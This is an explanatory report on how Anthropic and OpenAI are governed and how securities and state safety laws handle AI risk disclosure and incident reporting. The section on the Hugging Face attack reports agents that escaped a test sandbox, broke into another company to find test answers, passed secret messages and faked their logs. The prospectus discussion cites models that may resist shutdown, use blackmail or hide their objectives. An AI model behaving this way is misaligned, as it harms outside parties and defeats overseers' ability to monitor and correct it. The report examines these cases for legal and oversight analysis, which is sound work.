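Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations. Delaware requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The law professor Stavros Gadinis says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's high offer even if they thought him the wrong owner, but that directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the sale's effect on the public.

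But the public can't enforce the balancing requirement. Directors owe no duty to the people affected, and only shareholders can sue over it. At an unlisted company, the shareholders suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 2% stake would cost $30 billion, so listing made the duty far easier to enforce. A pension fund or a group of worried small investors can now meet the threshold.

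A lawsuit over how directors weighed the company's stated public benefit against other interests would probably fail. The decision stands if the directors were informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have made it. Even a failure to weigh these interests doesn't count as bad faith unless the certificate of incorporation says so, so directors are unlikely to owe damages personally. The stated benefit is also vague. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 certificate committed it to AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. A board could cite the later wording to justify either delaying a dangerous model or releasing it before a less careful rival does.

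A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Musk's xAI began as one in Nevada and had dropped the designation by May 2024.

### Who could stop a release at Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share, of which only A and N carry a financial interest.

| Class | Holder | Vote |
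|---|---|---|
| A | Investors, including the public | One vote a share on general matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors, a majority of the board |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

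Outside investors can't force or stop a release, because the seven co-founders outvote them on every general matter. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four co-founders control the Class F vote, since a majority of the seven decides how to cast it. This arrangement protects the company from investors who want faster releases, but it also leaves those who want slower ones without influence.

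The Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to protect Anthropic's public mission, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. It can't veto a model's release. It also can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected to vote against it, or replace them with others who would. Those directors would then need a majority of the board to overrule or remove Amodei.

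The trust may be one vote short of that majority. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three of the seven directors on its own and the shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If the founders opposed the trust, the seventh director could cast the deciding vote.

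The trust has been slow to use the power it had. Before the listing, it could elect four of the seven directors, but by early October one of those seats had been empty since May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, with Dario Amodei entitled to break a tie. The trust had a right to advance notice of some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, but its governing agreement was not public.

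In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If so, the trust protects the mission better from outside investors than from the people who run the company. That may be enough while the founders are among those most worried about AI, but the safeguard then depends on their judgement. The trust gains influence once most of the founders have left and the Class F share has lapsed.

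The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They have the distance from AI developers that Tallarita recommends, but would need good technical advice to meet Strine's standard. There is no public record of the committee, the full board or the trust stopping a release against management's wishes.

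After Altman's firing, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told anxious investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen there, according to TIME. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who advised Anthropic on the trust, told TheWrap that it could. Investors would welcome Israel's answer, but a board that can't remove its chief executive in a crisis is also a weak check on a dangerous release.

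### Who could stop a release at OpenAI

OpenAI restructured in October 2025 after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the operating company and can appoint and remove all its directors. On safety and security questions, the operating company's certificate requires its directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This duty is stricter than the ordinary balancing rule because directors may not weigh shareholders' profits against the mission, but they could still decide that releasing a risky model serves it.

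The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power at either company. Under the terms Delaware's attorney general announced, it can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the operating company's. Most of the foundation's other directors may sit on both boards, so they can be supervising a company they also help run.

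Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he couldn't say whether the committee had ever halted or delayed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. OpenAI paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, but it is unclear whether the committee was involved in that decision. Publishing how many models the committee has reviewed, delayed and refused would reveal no trade secrets and would let outsiders judge whether the committee uses its power.

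Because OpenAI's foundation is a charity, the attorneys general can go to court if its directors neglect its mission, without owning a share or proving a personal injury. Nobody outside Anthropic has that power over Anthropic's directors. The attorneys general can also try to enforce the undertakings OpenAI gave them, including the California agreement on safety reviews. To stop a particular model, though, they would have to learn of the danger and persuade a judge before the release. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack four months after it happened.

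## Telling investors about a risk to humanity

A company that sells shares to the American public must give buyers a prospectus describing the main ways they could lose money. These usually include competitors, lawsuits and recessions. Anthropic's prospectus also states that the company's technology could threaten humanity. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates share sales, reviews whether a prospectus informs buyers properly but doesn't decide whether the company's product is safe enough to sell.

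### What counts as material

The Supreme Court set the test for materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about what shareholders should have learned before voting on a takeover. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. Courts apply the same test to decisions to buy or sell shares. The Court rejected a looser test that covered anything a shareholder "might" find important, because companies afraid of lawsuits would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

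*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) held that the materiality of a possible event depends on its probability and its magnitude for the company. Basic, which made materials for the steel industry, denied three times that it was discussing a merger and then merged. Shareholders who had sold their stock before the merger announcement sued. Under the Court's test, merger talks can be material even when they will probably fail, because a merger matters so much to a small company.

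At the $83 price at which Anthropic sold its shares, a 0.1% chance of an accident that makes them worthless costs a buyer an average of 8.3 cents a share, and a 1% chance costs 83 cents. The Supreme Court has refused to set a numerical minimum for materiality. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a drug company had not disclosed reports that its cold remedy destroyed some users' sense of smell, and argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant. The Court held that they could still be material. Likewise, an AI developer can't dismiss a few escapes by its models from test environments just because the sample is small.

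### Why extinction fits the test badly

A shareholder can't lose more than the price of the shares, so for a purely financial investor the end of humanity is no worse than Anthropic's bankruptcy. A very small probability of extinction may therefore not be material under *Basic*, even though no event would do more harm.

It may even matter less, because extinction would also destroy every other investment. Suppose everyone dies next year with probability p. Otherwise, a sum invested in shares will be worth S, and the same sum in government bonds will be worth B. The expected values are:

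Shares: (1 − p) × S  
Bonds: (1 − p) × B

Shares are the better choice whenever S is greater than B, whatever p is. thezvi makes the same point about Anthropic's shares and bonds, which would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Afterwards, no share price would reflect the event, and no investor would be alive to claim compensation.

A catastrophe short of extinction could hurt an AI developer's investors more than other investors. If a model helped someone start an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, government bonds would still pay, but the developer might go bankrupt or lose the right to sell its models. The belief that AI could cause extinction can also affect the developer's share price now, if it leads legislators to restrict the technology or researchers to resign.

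An investor may also not want to finance something that could kill her. Courts usually assume that a reasonable investor cares about money, so this argument is weaker in law than it sounds. It is stronger for a public benefit corporation, because an investor might reasonably have chosen the company for its stated purpose. A general counsel doesn't need to settle the question before drafting, because the warning adds only a paragraph and omitting it invites a lawsuit.

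### The rules on risk factors

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on the content of filings, requires a company to describe the material factors that make its shares a risky investment. The company must explain in plain English how each risk affects it. The rule discourages warnings that would apply to any business, and a company that includes them must put them at the end under a separate heading. If the risk factors exceed 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

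The rule doesn't require probabilities, so a company can describe a 20% risk beside a one-in-a-million risk without saying which is more likely. Once its shares are listed, the company must include risk factors in its annual report and disclose material changes to them each quarter.

The SEC declared Anthropic's registration statement, which contains the prospectus, effective on 18 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). This allowed the sale to go ahead, but it is a federal crime to tell buyers that the declaration means the SEC approved the shares.

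### What Anthropic told buyers

The main passage on this risk in Anthropic's SEC filing says that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outside researchers and regulators that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks if developers don't use appropriate safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the passage at length. The passage gives no probability, although Dario Amodei has publicly put the risk of disaster at up to 25%. thezvi objects that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down the danger.

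Anthropic stated that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", and that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone make chemical or biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also warned that models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to keep running.

Anthropic admitted limits to its own safety testing. In a September draft, reported in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, it disclosed that models may know when staff are evaluating them, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Because models increasingly do the company's safety research, a misaligned model could undermine that research or introduce flaws into its successors. Nolan adds that the company expects its ability to measure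 alignment may decline as models get better at hiding their objectives. Staff might also discover a dangerous ability only after release and have to withdraw the model at significant expense, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

The filing describes AI that improves its own successors as both a danger and a commercial plan. In a passage quoted by Mint, Anthropic warned that development could move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". On thezvi's reading, the company also claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve such self-improvement. Investors can therefore lose money if the plan fails, and possibly also if it succeeds too quickly.

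Anthropic's directors can also make decisions that hurt the share price, since they may lawfully give up some profit for the company's public benefit. The founders' voting control makes it hard for investors to object. The company told buyers it "cannot assure" them that it will achieve its public benefit purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). thezvi thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. According to thezvi, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators even if other companies didn't, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

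The September draft called safety work "resource-intensive" but didn't give its cost. Investors would learn more from a figure Anthropic gave earlier that month. According to Hindustan Times, the company said safety took about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research in a sample week in July.

### SpaceX and Microsoft

According to Mint, risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing (about 28%), compared with 38 of more than 250 (at most 15%) in the filing by SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and listed in June 2026. The September draft had 80 pages of risk factors and 48 describing the business. But Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Many of Anthropic's pages concern ordinary matters such as suppliers, staff and data centres.

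According to Hindustan Times, Reuters observed that few companies, if any, had ever suggested that their product could lead to human extinction. In its annual report for the year to June 2024, Microsoft warned that AI systems might use biased data, produce harmful content or have broad effects on society, and that these could damage its reputation or lead to legal liability. The report did not discuss human extinction.

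Microsoft had a large software business that didn't depend on frontier models, so its shareholders would probably have lost a smaller share of their investment in the same AI accident. But the difference in wording also reflects what the companies' leaders believe and have said in public. A company whose chief executive has never mentioned extinction can more easily leave it out of its disclosures to investors, which gives other executives a reason to avoid mentioning it in public.

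### How the market responded

Anthropic sold its shares above the planned range of $70 to $78. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

Investors had known about the warnings since 28 September, when Reuters reported on the draft. In early October, prospective buyers still valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that they lowered their estimates to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November.

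These dates suggest that revenue and market conditions mattered more than the prospect of extinction, but they don't show that buyers thought the risk was low. Some may have disbelieved the warnings, while others may have believed them but reasoned that no other investment would survive extinction either. Buyers may also have learned little about the danger from the prospectus, because Amodei had discussed it for years.

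Smaller failures probably matter more to Anthropic's share price than existential risk does. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, said that the more immediate question was what "model misbehavior" meant for the company's ability to grow. Anthropic also warned that an accident at another developer could lead to a public backlash or strict regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business.

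### Warning of something that has already happened

A true warning can mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as a possibility. In 2018 Google found that a software fault had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of people on its social network, Google+. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators. Alphabet, Google's parent company, kept the fault secret, and its next two quarterly reports told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit let a shareholder lawsuit proceed in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

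Facebook's annual report for 2016 warned that outsiders could misuse its users' data, but the company already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data on millions of users. Facebook paid the SEC $100 million in 2019, and in 2023 the Ninth Circuit let part of a shareholder lawsuit proceed. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without ruling on the merits. Some other courts treat risk factors as statements only about the future, but Anthropic is based in San Francisco, where the Ninth Circuit's rulings apply.

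Anthropic's sentence on safeguards avoids presenting a known problem as hypothetical, because it states that people "have been" able to circumvent them. Its warning that AI systems "could" take harmful actions without human intervention is easier to challenge, because the company had already disclosed that its models hacked three organisations during tests. A claimant would have to show that the filing as a whole gave a false impression, and Anthropic could point to its other warnings and its public account of the breaches.

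A lawyer can prevent most such claims by checking every "could" and "may" in the risk factors against the company's incident log. If the event has already happened, the company should say so and describe how serious it was. This check has to continue after the listing, because a warning that was accurate then may be misleading by the next quarterly report.

A boilerplate warning such as "Our models may behave unexpectedly" would be true of any AI company, so investors learn nothing from it about the company that issued it. It also protects the company less than a specific warning would, because courts expect a warning to address the particular risk that later caused the loss.

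### Staff who disagree in public

Seven weeks before the prospectus became public, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The State of AI pointed out that Anthropic would soon have to state its view of the risks in a document signed by its directors and underwritten by large banks. Anthropic told buyers that it works to reduce existential risks but can't be sure of success, which is different from saying that it doesn't yet have a plan.

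The Supreme Court explained when such a difference matters in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). It held that a sincere opinion in a share offering can still mislead if the company omits facts about how it reached that opinion. If a prospectus stated, "We believe our safeguards are adequate", while the company's senior safety researchers had told managers the opposite, the company might have to disclose the disagreement, though it wouldn't have to disclose every employee's estimate.

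Public dissent may help the company in court. Buyers can't recover for an omission if the company proves that they already knew the missing fact, and many had probably read about Hubinger's post. A private message with the same content would be more dangerous for the company, because buyers couldn't have taken it into account.

Trying to silence employees would create its own risk. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a set of satirical risk factors written before the filing, includes the joke that a company might lose its staff if it stopped them from frightening everyone online. It would be better to ask employees for their evidence and correct the draft if they are right. OpenAI may need to do the same if it goes public. According to Fortune (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called the race towards self-improving AI risky and favours binding rules to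 slow it.

Securities law also restricts publicity around an offering. Anthropic cited this "quiet period" when it declined to answer questions from the *Los Angeles Times*. The restrictions are meant to stop companies from promoting shares outside the prospectus, but they can prevent executives from clarifying an alarming sentence. In 2004, after *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before its share sale, Google added the interview to its prospectus. A company can likewise add an executive's estimate of extinction risk, but it then becomes liable for the estimate as part of the filing.

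### Liability for the prospectus

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable for material errors and omissions in its registration statement, even if nobody intended to deceive. Directors, the officers who signed it and the underwriting banks are also liable unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care. This gives the banks a strong reason to question safety staff before the shares are sold.

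Damages depend on the offer price. If a buyer paid $111.50 on the first morning and the shares were worth $60 when she sued, she could recover at most $23 a share, the difference between $60 and the $83 offer price. The 980 million shares in the offering sold for about $81.3 billion, which is the upper limit on claims for those shares. The company can reduce the damages by proving that something else, such as a market crash, caused the fall. Buyers must also trace their shares to the offering, which becomes difficult once insiders sell other shares.

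No one can bring a section 11 claim more than three years after the offering, so in Anthropic's case the right expires in November 2029. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covered a decade. If a disaster in 2032 revealed an error in the 2026 prospectus, buyers could no longer sue under section 11.

Since 1995, a federal safe harbour has protected listed companies from private lawsuits over forecasts and other forward-looking statements accompanied by meaningful warnings. It excludes initial public offerings, so Anthropic couldn't rely on it for a forecast in its prospectus that future models would be safer. Anthropic could use an older doctrine under which courts dismiss claims over forecasts that came with specific warnings. Neither protects a false statement about the present, such as a claim that all test environments are sealed when some are not.

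### Lawsuits over safety claims

After an accident, shareholders often sue over what the company had said about safety. In 2010 an explosion at a coal mine owned by Massey Energy killed 29 people. Investors claimed that Massey had misrepresented its safety record, and the case settled for $265 million. After each of the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing said the plane was safe. In 2022 it paid the SEC $200 million over those statements, without admitting or denying wrongdoing.

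An AI developer could face similar claims under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against securities fraud. The rule also covers private share sales, so it applies to OpenAI before any listing. Investors must prove that the company intended to deceive them or was extremely reckless, and that they lost money because the truth came out. The rule prohibits half-truths but not pure silence, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024).

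Courts dismiss many of these cases because the statements were too vague for anyone to rely on. A statement like "Safety is our highest priority" usually doesn't create liability, but "An independent team tests every model before release" is a factual claim that a single untested model makes false. As with safety frameworks, a company therefore takes less legal risk if it avoids claims that anyone can check.

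### Whether disclosure makes anyone safer

The warnings protect Anthropic from investors who might later claim they weren't told of the risk, but they don't require it to delay a model or spend more on safety. Investors who dislike the risk can choose not to buy the shares, but others bought them above the planned price range, and people who own no shares have no say in whether the company takes the risk.

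The warnings could still hurt Anthropic in other lawsuits. A company that has told investors its safeguards fail can't easily tell an injured person, or a prosecutor enforcing SB 53, that the failure was unforeseeable. California's attorney general can also compare the prospectus with the company's safety framework. If one understates a danger that the other describes in detail, one of the documents may be misleading.

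The best evidence that disclosure can change conduct comes from mining. A 2010 American law required listed mine owners to include their safety violations in their financial reports, although anyone could already find the records on a government website. In a 2017 paper, Hans Christensen and colleagues compared those owners' mines with mines whose owners didn't have to report to the SEC. They found that the requirement reduced safety citations by 11%, injuries by 13%, and labour productivity by about 0.9%.

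Mine owners had to report counts of recent events, which investors could compare between companies and from year to year. Anthropic's risk factors mostly describe what might happen, so they give investors little to compare. A developer could report how many times its models escaped a test environment each quarter, how many releases it delayed for safety reasons, and what share of its computing power went to safety work. A raw count of escapes would penalize the company with the best monitoring, because that company would find more escapes. The SEC would need to define an escape and require each developer to report how much of its testing it monitored.

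## Reporting incidents and handling warnings from inside the company

The three state laws give AI developers between 24 hours and 15 days to report a serious accident, which the laws call a "critical safety incident", to the authorities. They define the term so narrowly that, according to California officials, it didn't cover the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company. Regulators therefore rely largely on what developers choose to disclose, and on employees who speak up, to learn about smaller failures.

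### Deadlines and recipients

| Law | Deadline | When the clock starts | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe it | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
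| SB 315 (Illinois, from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours | The developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The developer learns that its model was involved | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

In all three states, a developer must tell the police or another suitable public safety authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois notice as separate from the ordinary report, so a developer there should file both.

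Suppose a monitoring alert convinces engineers that a model has caused an injury, but they need three weeks to confirm it. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the engineers confirmed it. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* leaves less room for that argument, because its 72-hour deadline runs from when the company has a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. A company covered by both laws should work to the shorter deadline. The first report can be brief, giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The company can amend it later.

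The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Serious incidents include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice gives signatories two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harms. They must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

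### The four events that count in California

SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, defines a critical safety incident as any of these:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

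New York and Illinois use the same list of reportable incidents. If a foreign government steals a model's weights, the clause on weights doesn't require the developer to report the theft until someone is hurt as a result, and by then the developer can't get the weights back. The clause on catastrophic risk, on its natural reading, applies only after a disaster causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The clause on loss of control has a much lower threshold and applies after a single injury, such as a broken arm.

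Only the deception clause can apply before anyone suffers harm. This also weakens the 24-hour rule, which covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. Suppose a model escaped and began shutting down a hospital's computers, putting patients in imminent danger. The 24-hour duty would not apply if nobody had yet been injured and the model had not deceived its developer.

Official summaries can make the reporting duty sound broader than it is. A press release on the California State Senate website from Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, gives "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of reportable incidents but omits the condition that someone must be hurt.

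### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to look for them. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI connected it to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. About 700 agents took part. They also left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

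Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. This is clearly right for three of the four clauses. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the clauses on weights and loss of control don't apply. The clause on catastrophic risk doesn't apply either, because the damage was far below $1 billion. The attack did have two of the causes in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and evaded their developer's control.

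Whether the deception clause applies is a closer question. The law's text excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception aimed at the developer's controls. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking and had not asked the agents to leave the test environment or fake their logs. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. OpenAI could answer that cheating on a test doesn't demonstrate a materially greater risk of mass death. The state may also have had less evidence of deception when Snow gave its view, because outside investigators didn't publish their account of the agents' behaviour until late August.

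A general counsel with similar facts should probably file a report. The report would be exempt from public records requests, and wrongly failing to file could cost a large frontier developer up to $1 million. Filing carries some legal risk, because an opposing lawyer who obtained the report could treat it as an admission that the model had increased catastrophic risk. The company can reduce this legal risk by stating in the report that it is filing as a precaution and explaining why it doubts the incident qualifies.

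The public learned about the attack because both companies chose to disclose it. OpenAI also let outside researchers investigate. It limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregularities as early as May, and they agreed not to examine whether its safeguards had been effective. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". California has since sued OpenAI over the attack under laws other than SB 53.

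### What Wiener and OpenAI proposed

Soon after the attack, Wiener told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law but that his work wasn't finished. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, an earlier bill of his that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including through a model acting on its own without a user's request or a critical failure of controls. Reporting wouldn't have required an injury, so Wiener's claim is plausible, though OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack made mass casualties more likely.

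On 4 September, Wiener joined Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the New York and Illinois laws, in calling for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework. AI developers would negotiate it with each other and outside parties would verify it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The legislators said it shouldn't replace government action. The framework would address how fast companies develop AI, but would not require them to report another escape to the state.

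On 22 August, the date given in Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger protection against models that circumvent internal controls. These proposals closely fit the July attack, but the passages quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* concern monitoring and security, and don't say that developers must report what they find. An amendment would need to add that duty and drop the injury requirement for cases where a model attacks an outsider.

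California's definition of an incident appears not to have changed. The legislative session ended on 31 August, nine days after OpenAI's statement. Newsom later signed two bills that set standards for independent AI audits and create a register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. As CBS News describes them, neither bill makes an event like the July attack reportable. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but the act's yearly review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The legislature would have to revisit the definition of an incident on its own initiative.

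### Which employees the law protects

SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A danger that might kill ten people doesn't meet the second condition, because it is below the act's threshold for catastrophic risk.

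A covered employee may report the problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct it. The developer may not retaliate against the employee for such a report, or use a contract or policy to prevent one. The act's list does not include journalists, the public or the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the developer's own incident reports.

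Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Someone who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation, and every quarter the company must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except anyone accused in them. A covered employee who later sues must show that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal or other punishment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

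Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (San Francisco Public Press), criticised late amendments that Wiener accepted after bargaining with industry. The amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and which problems people can safely report. Winshell notes that the final text leaves out thousands of low- and mid-level staff, as well as freelancers, temporary workers, outside partners and board members. An engineer who maintains the test environment might notice a model escaping from it before the safety team does, yet have no protection under the act because safety isn't formally part of the job.

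California's general whistleblower law fills part of this gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to a manager. SB 53 expressly preserves that law, so the engineer could safely report that the company had skipped a step in its safety framework. But if the company had followed its framework and the model still seemed likely to kill people, the engineer might have no violation to report. The narrow definition most clearly fails to protect people who warn about a danger that breaks no law.

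Illinois copied California's definition of a covered employee and lets those employees use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, but New York's general labour law protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a violation or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. In this respect, staff in New York are better protected than staff in California. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, is also broader than California's law because it covers contractors, shareholders and board members as well as employees.

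### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and that neither company was behaving responsibly (RMF24, *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*). Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

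Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as an attempt to promote the company. He still held shares in OpenAI, a possible conflict of interest, but he had criticised OpenAI too. He said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. But he worried about where competition would lead. Mills (2026) quoted him in *Scoop* as saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

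SB 53 would probably not have protected Coxon if he had stayed and Anthropic had punished him for the post. A pretraining researcher isn't obviously responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, he described a danger from the whole industry rather than a specific one from Anthropic's activities, and X is not one of the reporting channels listed in the act.

A general counsel shouldn't ignore such a warning. The most urgent task is to find out whether the employee knows of an unreported incident or a promise in the safety framework that the company has broken. An interview with a journalist doesn't settle that, so someone outside the employee's chain of command should ask directly and record the answer. If there is an incident, the reporting period may already have started. If there isn't, the general counsel should still tell the board about the warning and compare it with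 the company's public statements about safety.

Company lawyers also need to check exit agreements. In 2024 OpenAI released former employees from non-disparagement terms after press reports that people who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Trying to buy a critic's silence would make the critic's warning more credible. A developer can ask departing staff to keep model weights and other trade secrets confidential, but it should state plainly that they may still report to the authorities.

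Hubinger's reply is a harder case because he still worked for Anthropic, and as head of alignment science he is much more likely to be a covered employee. Suppose a company disciplines a researcher in his position, who had earlier raised the danger with a manager, for a post on X. The post isn't a protected report under SB 53, but the conversation with the manager may be. If the researcher shows that the conversation contributed to the discipline, the company has to prove that it would have acted over the post alone. Answering the researcher's argument is usually safer and more useful than disciplining them.

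### When a lawyer must go to the board

US lawyers follow their state's professional rules, most of which are based on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Under Model Rule 1.13, a company's lawyer represents the company, not its chief executive. The lawyer must act if they know that someone in the company is breaking the law, or breaching a duty to the company, in a way likely to cause the company substantial injury. This normally means taking the matter to someone more senior and, if necessary, to the board.

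Rule 1.13 applies only when there is a violation. If the company has complied with its framework, the general counsel probably doesn't have to tell the board even that the head of safety fears mass deaths. If the chief executive has ordered staff to skip a review that the framework requires, the company is violating SB 53. A $1 million penalty might not be a substantial injury to a company worth billions, but an accident that the review could have prevented would be. A sensible general counsel would tell the board in both cases, because directors need the information to meet their duty of oversight and lawyers must keep a client informed.

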